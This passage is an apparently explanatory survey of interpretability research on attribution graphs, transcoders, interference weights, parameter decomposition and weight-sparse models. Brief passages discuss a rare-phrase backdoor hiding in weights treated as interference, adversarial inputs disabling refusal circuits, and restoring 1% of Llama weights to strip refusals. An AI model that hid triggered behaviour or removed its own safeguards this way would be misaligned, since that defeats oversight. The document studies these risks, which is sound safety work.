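Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and recorded how much later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72, so the graph can usually be used to identify which effects are large.

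They then made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). The disagreement grew considerably over further layers, so predictions are least reliable for long chains, which are often why people draw the graph.

Their case studies don't fully resolve this, because they usually changed several features at once and reported the range of layers with the strongest effect. Such tests can confirm a mechanism's general structure but not its individual edges.

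How much of an output the graph explains also depends on which score is used. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the completeness score was 0.80. A second score, which counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to input tokens rather than to error terms, was 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37, so the cross-layer version mainly increased the share of influence that could be traced to the input.

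### Why a head attended to a token

Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can't show why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this made the graph useless. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph links this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it.

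Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this missing part a few months later. A head scores each pair of tokens by combining the vector of the token it is attending from (the query) with that of the token it might attend to (the key). If both vectors are sums of features, then apart from bias and error terms,

score = the sum, over every query feature i and key feature j, of aᵢaⱼ(vᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

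where the a's are activations, the v's are feature directions and W is a table of the head's weights. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. With 100 active features at each token there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers look at the largest.

For the second "Aunt", the largest terms came from heads that attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already copied to the token "Sally" the fact that the previous word was "Aunt". When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key side of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts.

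They also explained part of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The heads attended to option B because "correct answer" features were active on 1945. How the model recognised 1945 as correct remained unclear, because error terms hid the relevant inputs.

The extension is difficult to apply with transcoders because the number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders at every layer instead. This makes effects through the MLPs nonlinear and may make the edges even more specific to the prompt.

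Explaining a token's score also doesn't fully explain how much attention it gets, because that depends on the other tokens' scores. With two tokens, a token that scores 5 gets 99% of the attention if the other scores 0, but only half if the other also scores 5. The method provides the scores for all the tokens, but researchers still have to work out by hand which of the other tokens matter.

### Absent features, error terms and overly specific features

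Inactive features don't appear in the graph either, even when their inactivity explains the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and topics suppress "can't answer" features. These are off when the model is asked about Michael Jordan, so the graph omits them. Researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Without a good idea of what to compare, they would have had to choose from tens of millions of inactive features.

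Error terms cause a different kind of gap, because they affect later features but have no inputs of their own, so tracing stops there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't identify what triggered the refusal. A dictionary is likely to do worst on unusual text, which may be what a researcher needs to explain.

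Even a correct feature may be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none. Larger dictionaries tended to have more specific features. Two prompts can therefore produce graphs with different features even if the model handles them in the same way. Supernodes hide this problem within one graph, but someone has to decide which features to group for each graph.

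### A dictionary that is right for the wrong reason

An error term shows that the dictionary predicted the wrong output. It can't show that the dictionary predicted the right output by a different method from the network's. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

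A transcoder trained on sparse random inputs learns almost exactly these features. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), turn up repeatedly, as 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises p and outputs p:

p · ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)

The original layer has no such feature, since it treats every input separately. The transcoder learned one because the sparsity penalty favours the memorised solution, which needs only one active feature on p, over the correct solution, which needs three.

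Suppose that λ = 1 and b = 2, and that no other feature is active. At x = p, the dot product is 3, so the feature has the value 1 and the output is exactly right. There is therefore no error term, and a completeness score would be perfect. But the graph attributes the first output to all three inputs, when it depends only on the first. Setting the second input to zero would reveal the mistake, because the original layer would still give 1 for the first output, while the transcoder would give ReLU(2 − 2) = 0.

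Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output. At p, each of the first three outputs of the real layer responds only to its own input, while the memorised feature makes each respond to all three inputs. Penalising the difference between the two Jacobians largely removed the memorised feature.

Superposition complicates the remedy, because a transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would also have to reproduce side effects. If a feature is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian will contain one large effect for that feature and nine small ones for other things the same neurons store. Olah describes all of this as preliminary, and the example shows that the fault can occur but doesn't establish how common it is.

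Cross-layer transcoders can reproduce a network's outputs while skipping one of its steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a hand-built network that checks whether exactly one of a and b is on and exactly one of c and d is on. Its first layer makes the two comparisons and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the second step.

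The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. A feature that writes a direction of length 1 to each of four layers counts as √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write a direction of length 1 to one layer count as 4 in total.

Real models show signs of the same problem. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, which didn't happen with separate transcoders. In Gemma-2-2B, the two kinds of transcoder led to different accounts of how the model continues a well-known software licence with the word "sell". The graph from separate transcoders included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering these features also worked on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation. Nobody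 knows how Gemma does this, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer graph could be right.

Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a milder case in the Copenhagen example, where features for "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" strengthen each other across layers but the cross-layer graph doesn't show it. This graph is shorter and easier to read partly because it leaves out steps that the model may take.

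### Do the graphs need a dictionary?

Dictionaries also take a lot of computation to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for a model with 9 billion weights takes about 3,800 hours on a high-end graphics processor. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary MLP neurons would work as well.

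For their main test, Arora and colleagues used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The parents" or "The secretaries near the cars", and the score is how strongly it prefers the correct form of a verb ("are") over the incorrect one ("is"). For each of four kinds of sentence, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 more to test it.

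They ranked the neurons by attribution, kept the top k, and replaced all other activations with their averages. If m is the average score, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the whole model − m with nothing)

"Nothing" means that every activation has its average value. Completeness has the same formula, but the circuit's activations are set to their averages and everything else is left intact. It should be 0, because removing a complete circuit should remove the behaviour. The completeness score for graphs is a different measure, for which higher is better. If the preference is 4 for the whole model, 0 with nothing, 3.6 with only the circuit and 0.4 without it, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

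Two choices made the neurons competitive with features from sparse autoencoders. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's outputs, each of which is a sum over many hidden neurons. Using the hidden neurons themselves gave circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which fixes the attention patterns, the normalising divisors and part of each neuron's activation function, much as the local replacement model does. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token, but with both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness and matched the autoencoder features for sparsity.

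They also repeated the Dallas example in the chat version of the model. Tracing found 257 neurons, not counting 12 they had excluded by hand. From the 257 they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. The selection makes this agreement less striking, since even random directions in BERT had seemed meaningful to annotators. Steering is better evidence, because changing five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

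The experiments don't test whether the model has little superposition. A sparse circuit uses few neurons for one behaviour, but those neurons may have any number of other uses. In the four-feature network, for a picture with more fur than average and no windows or doors, a circuit consisting of the first neuron alone has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0 for the fur output, both perfect scores. The same neuron also stores the window feature, but the test can't detect this because the picture has no windows.

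How much superposition we should expect also depends on the task. Almost every English sentence requires the model to track whether nouns are singular or plural. In toy models, common and important features are the most likely to get their own dimensions, so agreement should be among the tasks with the least superposition. The Dallas circuit is a harder test, and its neurons appear to have other uses. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one for words ending in "un". These neurons are therefore polysemantic, but that doesn't prove superposition.

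Neurons could also match a sparse autoencoder without being good units themselves if the autoencoder's features are too specific or miss part of what the layer contains. Ameisen and colleagues found that their features were easier to interpret than neurons, but they counted only neurons above a certain activation. Arora and colleagues point out that this leaves out the obvious comparison, which is to run the same tracing method on all the neurons.

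The result most directly supports the narrower claim that superposition is a smaller obstacle on one task than many researchers had assumed. On such a task, neurons have an advantage over a dictionary because they are part of the model itself and leave no error terms. To learn how much superposition there is, a researcher would have to find out what else the 200 neurons do, for instance by tracing circuits for many unrelated tasks and checking whether the same neurons keep appearing. They would then have to test whether those uses interfere when one text involves several at once.

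## Interference weights and claims about the whole network

Nobody can trace a circuit for every task a language model performs, so a researcher who wants to know everything a set of neurons does needs another approach, such as reading the weights. Unlike activations, weights don't change between inputs, so a list of the connections between features would describe the network on every input. Superposition complicates this too, because features that share dimensions also share the weights that connect them.

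### Weights in superposition

A virtual weight is the effective connection between two features. In the simplest case, it is the dot product of the earlier feature's output direction and the later feature's input direction. Suppose a new layer in the four-feature network detects animals by applying the weights (1, 1) to h = (fur − window, ears − door). The virtual weights into this detector are 1 from fur, 1 from ears, −1 from window and −1 from door. A designer would choose 1, 1, 0 and 0, but no weights on h can produce this, because the virtual weight from window is always the negative of the one from fur.

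The same limit applies to larger networks. When n features pass through m dimensions, the table of virtual weights between them is the product of an n-by-m table and an m-by-n table, so its rank is at most m. A circuit that copied every feature would need a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else, which has rank n. If n is larger than m, the network has to drop some features or accept unwanted connections. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls this weight superposition and calls the unwanted connections interference weights.

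Their note is informal, and they describe its results as preliminary. They used the same kind of autoencoder as Elhage and colleagues, but treated it as a tiny circuit that copies 100 features to 100 outputs through 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 2% of inputs. The table WᵀW contains 10,000 virtual weights, all computed from only 2,000 trained weights. The 100 on the diagonal do the copying. If every direction has length 1, the squares of the other 9,900 add up to at least n(n − m)/m = 400, so their root-mean-square size is at least 0.2.

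### Two definitions

Olah and colleagues consider two main ways to define interference:

- **By comparison with ideal weights.** Suppose we could train the virtual weights directly, without passing anything through 20 dimensions. The values that training would reach are the ideal weights, and interference is the difference between the observed weights and the ideal ones.
- **By effect on the loss.** The loss is the error that training minimises. If removing a virtual weight leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it, that weight is interference.

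The definitions often agree. In the four-feature network, the virtual weight from fur to the window output is −1. Its ideal value is 0, and removing it never makes the output worse, so it is interference by either definition.

Two definitions of interference give different results for a copying weight of 0.8 whose ideal value is 1. If interference is the difference from the ideal weight, this weight contains −0.2 of interference. If weights are instead classified by their effect on the loss, the whole weight is real, because removing it would stop the network from copying the feature.

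The two definitions differ more when features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues found that "December" helps their network reconstruct "Christmas". If we could train the virtual weights directly, the network could copy each word perfectly without using the others, so the ideal weight from "December" to "Christmas" is zero. But in the compressed network, removing this weight on its own would usually make the reconstruction of "Christmas" worse. The weight is therefore interference by the first definition but real by the second. The second definition seems more useful for explaining a network as it is, since the network relies on this connection.

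### Why size isn't enough

In the copying network, the largest weights are usually the real ones. Comparing two networks trained from different random starting points also helps identify them, because the copying weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

Useful weights are harder to separate from interference weights in real networks. Earlier work on a one-layer language model had found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The feature's useful weights overlapped in size with its apparent interference weights. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues trained networks to approximate a circuit in which each output combines several inputs, with useful weights anywhere between 0 and 1. The networks had to pass the circuit's 128 features through 16 dimensions. Many useful weights were no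 larger than the interference weights, so no cut-off could separate the two.

Measuring the effect of every weight on the loss would solve this, but a dictionary with 10 million features has 10¹⁴ possible pairs to measure. Olah and colleagues therefore tried measures that need less computation, such as a weight's average effect on its target and how often it has any effect. These looked more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they preserved than by how many of the useful weights they found. Preserving most of the benefit may be enough for many purposes, since losing a hundred unimportant weights can matter less than losing an important one.

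### The weight from "IN" to "utions"

The toy networks show that interference weights can occur. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson found them in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out normalisation, so the connection along each path is a fixed product of matrices. They also replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features plus an error term.

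They then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs, including the weights that determine attention. There were about 331 million, over 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. The original model has fewer parameters because all these connections pass through the same 256 dimensions.

One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. The model still predicts "E" correctly, because other paths lower the score for "utions" and all of them give "E" a fairly high score. No path ranks "E" first on its own. The MLP, for instance, ranks "ATION" first.

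To find such weights systematically, Turner and colleagues measure two properties. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w from a source with activation s to an output token with probability p, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² × (the average of s² p(1 − p))

A large weight to a very unlikely token hardly changes the prediction. If s is 1, a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.001 has an effectiveness of about 0.002. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, which is 40 times as large.

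A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the researcher removes it. The weight is helpful if this number is positive and harmful if it is negative. Removing the weight of 2 from the example lowers the loss by about 0.0009 whenever some other token comes next, and raises it by about 2 whenever the weight's own token comes next. The weight is therefore helpful if its token comes next more than about once in 2,300 times. The weight for "utions" is harmful because "utions" never comes next.

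Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place, behind "T". For some features, though, the largest weights are helpful too. A feature for Chinese text, for example, has its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters. Sorting by effectiveness can also leave many harmful weights among the effective ones, as it does for a feature that responds to the ends of French words.

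The largest weights can mislead even when they aren't harmful. One feature responds to line breaks in lists of declarations in code, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. These weights almost cancel a second positional contribution, which arrives through attention, so the two together act as a constant. The informative weights are negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which stop the feature from responding to those tokens. A researcher who read the large position weights without the contribution from attention would look for a dependence on position that hardly exists.

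### How much can we remove?

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a network small enough to read. Turner and colleagues removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The loss is in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. Guessing uniformly among all 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32 nats, and the trained model's loss is 3.38.

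| Share of virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Most of the virtual weights have almost no effect on average, but the remaining 15% still amounts to about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1%, roughly the size of the original model, hurt performance badly.

A better measure might not reduce the number much further. Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights, using a billion tokens of text, and found that 47.6% were helpful on average, though many of these helped very little. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would require about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, and keeping 99% would require 13.6%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

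The harmful weights in the sample did about 8% as much harm as the helpful ones did good. Interference is therefore a bigger problem for someone reading the weights than for the network's predictions. Removing it isn't enough to make this network readable. Turner and colleagues suspect a better choice of features would help more. For example, if the model handles tokens in groups such as languages or parts of speech, one connection between groups could replace thousands between individual tokens.

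Measuring weights one by one is impractical in a large model, but researchers can instead learn which ones to keep. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, train a single ranking of a model's parts by repeatedly choosing a random number k, keeping mainly the top k parts, and adjusting the ranking to reduce the loss. They used this method to select 1% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Restoring those weights to their values before chat training stopped the model from refusing requests while preserving its other abilities. Learned rankings can therefore work with billions of ordinary weights, but a large dictionary has far more virtual weights than that.

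### Features that never meet

Local analysis avoids most interference weights without having to identify them. An attribution graph, for example, leaves out every weight between features that are never active together. *Circuit Tracing* reports many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose two features were never active together across millions of tokens. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was the main reason for studying attribution graphs. Graphs also include only likely outputs, so the weight from "IN" to "utions" would usually be missing.

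Interference may also be largest between features that are never active together. Olah and colleagues trained a network on two sets of 100 features. Each input activated two features, both from the same set. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. This is expected, because training doesn't penalise an overlap that never causes an error. It also agrees with the result for the two sets of ten features, where almost all the overlap was between the sets.

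This makes local analysis easier, but it also means a researcher who studies only one set learns nothing about the largest interference weights. If an unusual input activates features from both sets, those weights will affect the output in ways the researcher had no reason to expect from the local analysis.

One compromise keeps the virtual weights but reduces those between features that are rarely active together. *Circuit Tracing* introduced one such measure, target-weighted expected residual attribution. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the adjusted weights can differ greatly from the originals and depend on the dataset used to count which features occur together. On texts about animals, for example, the measure could remove a connection from a fur feature to a window feature that matters on pictures of cats at windows. The adjusted weights cover more inputs than a single graph,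 but they no longer describe the network on every input.

### Why local bases may not be enough

Elhage and colleagues want to be able to say that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive someone. They doubt that local bases can support such a claim. Their argument depends on three premises:

1. A claim that a network never does something covers every input.
2. A local basis describes the network only in the neighbourhood where researchers have tested it.
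3. When features outnumber dimensions, nobody can merge all the local bases into one basis for the whole space.

If these are all true, a local basis can't support the claim by itself, and neither can a basis made by combining local ones. Elhage and colleagues conclude only that local bases seem unlikely to provide an account that holds for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data.

They would prefer a complete list of the network's features, because anyone with such a list could check a claim about all the features by going through them one by one. They expect a capable model to have features for deception, since a model that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour too. The useful claim would be that these features play no part in certain circuits.

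Interference weights also matter for the claim that a feature has no connection to a circuit. If two features have random directions, the virtual weight between them is almost never exactly zero, so the claim would be false for nearly every feature and circuit if taken literally. It has to mean that no connection matters, and checking this requires some way to separate real weights from interference.

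### A claim about most inputs

A safety claim arguably doesn't need to cover every input. Nobody proves that a bridge can never collapse, and a very low probability of failure may be enough. For a neural network, we can estimate that probability without understanding the mechanism. If a behaviour doesn't occur on a million randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that it occurs on fewer than about 3 in a million.

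This is a good answer for many uses, but a system that handles 100 million requests a day could still show the behaviour 300 times a day. The estimate also applies only to inputs chosen in the same way as the test inputs. People who want to cause the behaviour will search for unusual inputs, and they need only one that works.

Effectiveness and helpfulness have the same limitation, because they are averages over a dataset. Removing 70% of the virtual weights in the one-layer model does little harm on average, but some of those weights may determine the answer on particular inputs. An account of the mechanism is most valuable when it predicts what the model will do on such inputs, which random testing is unlikely to find.

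The premise about every input is therefore too strong for ordinary reliability, which only requires a claim about nearly all inputs. It is more reasonable when the inputs may come from an attacker, or when a single failure would be very damaging.

### Many neighbourhoods and a detector

Another response is to analyse many neighbourhoods and build a detector for inputs outside all of them. The system could then refuse those inputs or pass them to a person. This changes the claim to "the network never does this on any input the detector accepts", which a set of local analyses might support.

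The detector would have to respond to features that the local analyses left out, and superposition can make that impossible. Full fur with a window can produce the same activations as moderate fur alone, so a detector whose only input is those activations can't distinguish the two pictures. It would need the picture itself or an earlier layer as input.

The number of neighbourhoods is another problem. Suppose a researcher can describe a model's behaviour on each of 1,000 topics. A text can also combine topics, and 1,000 topics form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Interference between topics appears only in these combinations. The detector will reject a lot of ordinary text if it rejects every combination, but if it accepts them, it will accept text that the local analyses don't cover.

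Some mechanisms probably work the same way across many topics, so the researcher wouldn't have to study every combination separately. But local evidence can't show which ones do. In BERT, for example, one neuron seemed to have a clear but different meaning on each dataset. The approach is most convincing for a system with a narrow job, such as sorting a known type of medical image, where it is practical to reject unusual inputs.

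### A list instead of a basis

The premise about merging is true, because a basis can't have more directions than the space has dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues want a list of features, such as a dictionary, and two local bases of ten directions each can still form a list of 20. So the premise doesn't rule out every way of combining local results.

The combined list lacks the connections between neighbourhoods. Two sets of ten features have 400 virtual weights connecting one layer's features to the next layer's copies of them. Studying each set separately covers only the 200 weights within the sets. With 100 sets of equal size, this approach covers only 1% of the weights. If the directions are accurate, the researcher can calculate the missing weights without more data, but learning which of them matter requires inputs that activate features from different sets.

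Finding the directions one at a time is also difficult. In a network without superposition, a researcher could find one feature, remove its direction from the activations, and look for the next feature in what is left. Elhage and colleagues point out that this fails in superposition even if the first direction is correct. In the four-feature network, removing the fur direction sets the first neuron to zero, which also removes the window feature.

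### Can we ignore interference?

All of this matters less if interference weights are irrelevant to the claims people want to make. Olah and colleagues think this may be true for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They regard interference weights as essentially noise, which training leaves in place but doesn't favour. If so, a researcher could analyse only the real weights when studying a model's goals, and consider interference separately when studying how someone might attack the model. They say they aren't fully convinced and that the claim needs serious scrutiny. They also suggest that whether any global analysis is possible may depend on it.

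One reason to agree is that complicated behaviour requires many weights to work together. A model that deceived people skilfully in many situations would need circuits for tracking what they believe and choosing what to tell them. Random side effects of features sharing dimensions are unlikely to form such circuits, but training can build them if they help reduce the loss.

But an attacker can use interference to cause a large error, as adversarial examples show, and even a simple error can be harmful if it switches off a circuit that refuses dangerous requests. The researcher also has to classify the weights using some dataset. Suppose a model has learned to behave badly when it sees a rare phrase that never appears in that dataset. The weights that respond to the phrase have no measured effect, so the loss definition counts them as interference. A researcher who ignored them would miss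 the mechanism behind the bad behaviour.

Claiming that interference weights are unlikely to create a complex goal is safer than claiming that everything classified as interference is safe to ignore.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Virtual weights depend on a dictionary of features, which may be incomplete or wrong. Parameter decomposition avoids this dependence by splitting the network's own weights into parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Goodfire, 2026), Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

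The method represents each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in the layer's input and writes one direction in its output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the subcomponents can describe computations in superposition. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, from 0 to 1. The subcomponents are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible important for any one token.

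The main requirement is that removing any combination of unimportant subcomponents shouldn't change the output much. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both has no effect, so a test that removes everything unimportant at once could count both as unimportant. Removing only one changes the output by 3, so both count as important under the stricter requirement. The requirement also discourages memorised shortcuts, like the one Olah found in a transcoder, because a subcomponent that exists only for one input has to be harmless on all the others. The method tries random combinations and also searches for those that change the output most.

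Braun and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were ever important. The network used 205 on an average token. Many subcomponents had clear roles, such as responding to forms of the verb "to be". Subcomponents in attention layers usually spread across several heads. Allowing four times as many subcomponents hardly changed the number in use, whereas features in larger transcoders kept splitting into more specific ones.

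The table shows how well the parts reproduced the model. The last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| What remained at each token | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the others reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
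| Only those with an importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |

Together, the subcomponents almost reproduce the model, as they should. The important ones alone perform only as well as the model did about a tenth of the way through its training, which is a large gap for a method meant to find everything that matters on each token. At similar levels of sparsity, the decomposition still increased the loss less than transcoders did, but most of this advantage disappeared when Braun and colleagues gave both methods the same training objective.

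The search for damaging combinations gave worse results. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320. Removing the wrong combination of supposedly unimportant parts can therefore completely change what the model predicts.

Braun and colleagues argue that perfect robustness to this search isn't necessarily desirable. Superposition suggests one reason. Suppose that 10,000 subcomponents each shift an output by 0.01, half up and half down, so they cancel. Removing a random half typically shifts the output by 0.5, but removing all the downward ones shifts it by 50. A correct decomposition of a network with many small interference effects could therefore fail the strictest test. But a failure still rules out the claim that the unimportant parts are irrelevant in every combination,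 and a guarantee about all inputs would need that kind of claim.

The method also assumes that a network's weights are a sum of separate mechanisms, which Olah and colleagues question. Suppose a network has to double two features stored as +1 and −1 in one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If two mechanisms each contributed a weight of 2, their sum would be 4 instead of the required 2. One could count the shared weight as a single mechanism, but this is less natural when features share only some of their weights and need different values. Turner and colleagues also note that multiplying subcomponents from successive layers gives virtual weights with similar interference, because the layers still communicate through the same limited number of dimensions.

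### Training with fewer weights

Researchers can train a network that is easier to explain than an ordinary one. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made it harder for the network to spread one feature over many neurons.

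They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head uses the first to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even here most of their connections do something else.

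Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 50 give 0.04, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The complete model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. It also used two brackets for a simple list when an earlier comment contained an extra open bracket.

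The researchers used the mechanism to predict errors on inputs unlike the ones they had studied, and the predictions were right. This is good evidence that an explanation found on a narrow task can apply outside it. They based the predictions on their understanding of what the circuit calculated, and could not have made them from a high score on the original task.

It still falls short of reading the whole network from its weights. Gao and colleagues found the circuits by starting from particular tasks, and they expect the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without data from its task. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Some nodes have a single meaning on all the training data, but others don't, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Turner and colleagues also cite a replication by Drori, who found that small, readable circuits in such models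 can misrepresent what the model computes.

A more serious limit is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with similar abilities. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models, so they tried connecting a sparse model to an ordinary one with "bridges", which translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other kind of mark. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect.

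To save more compute, they suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. This could help show that a system is safe on those inputs, but it would again be a local analysis, and its users would still need to recognise inputs it doesn't cover.
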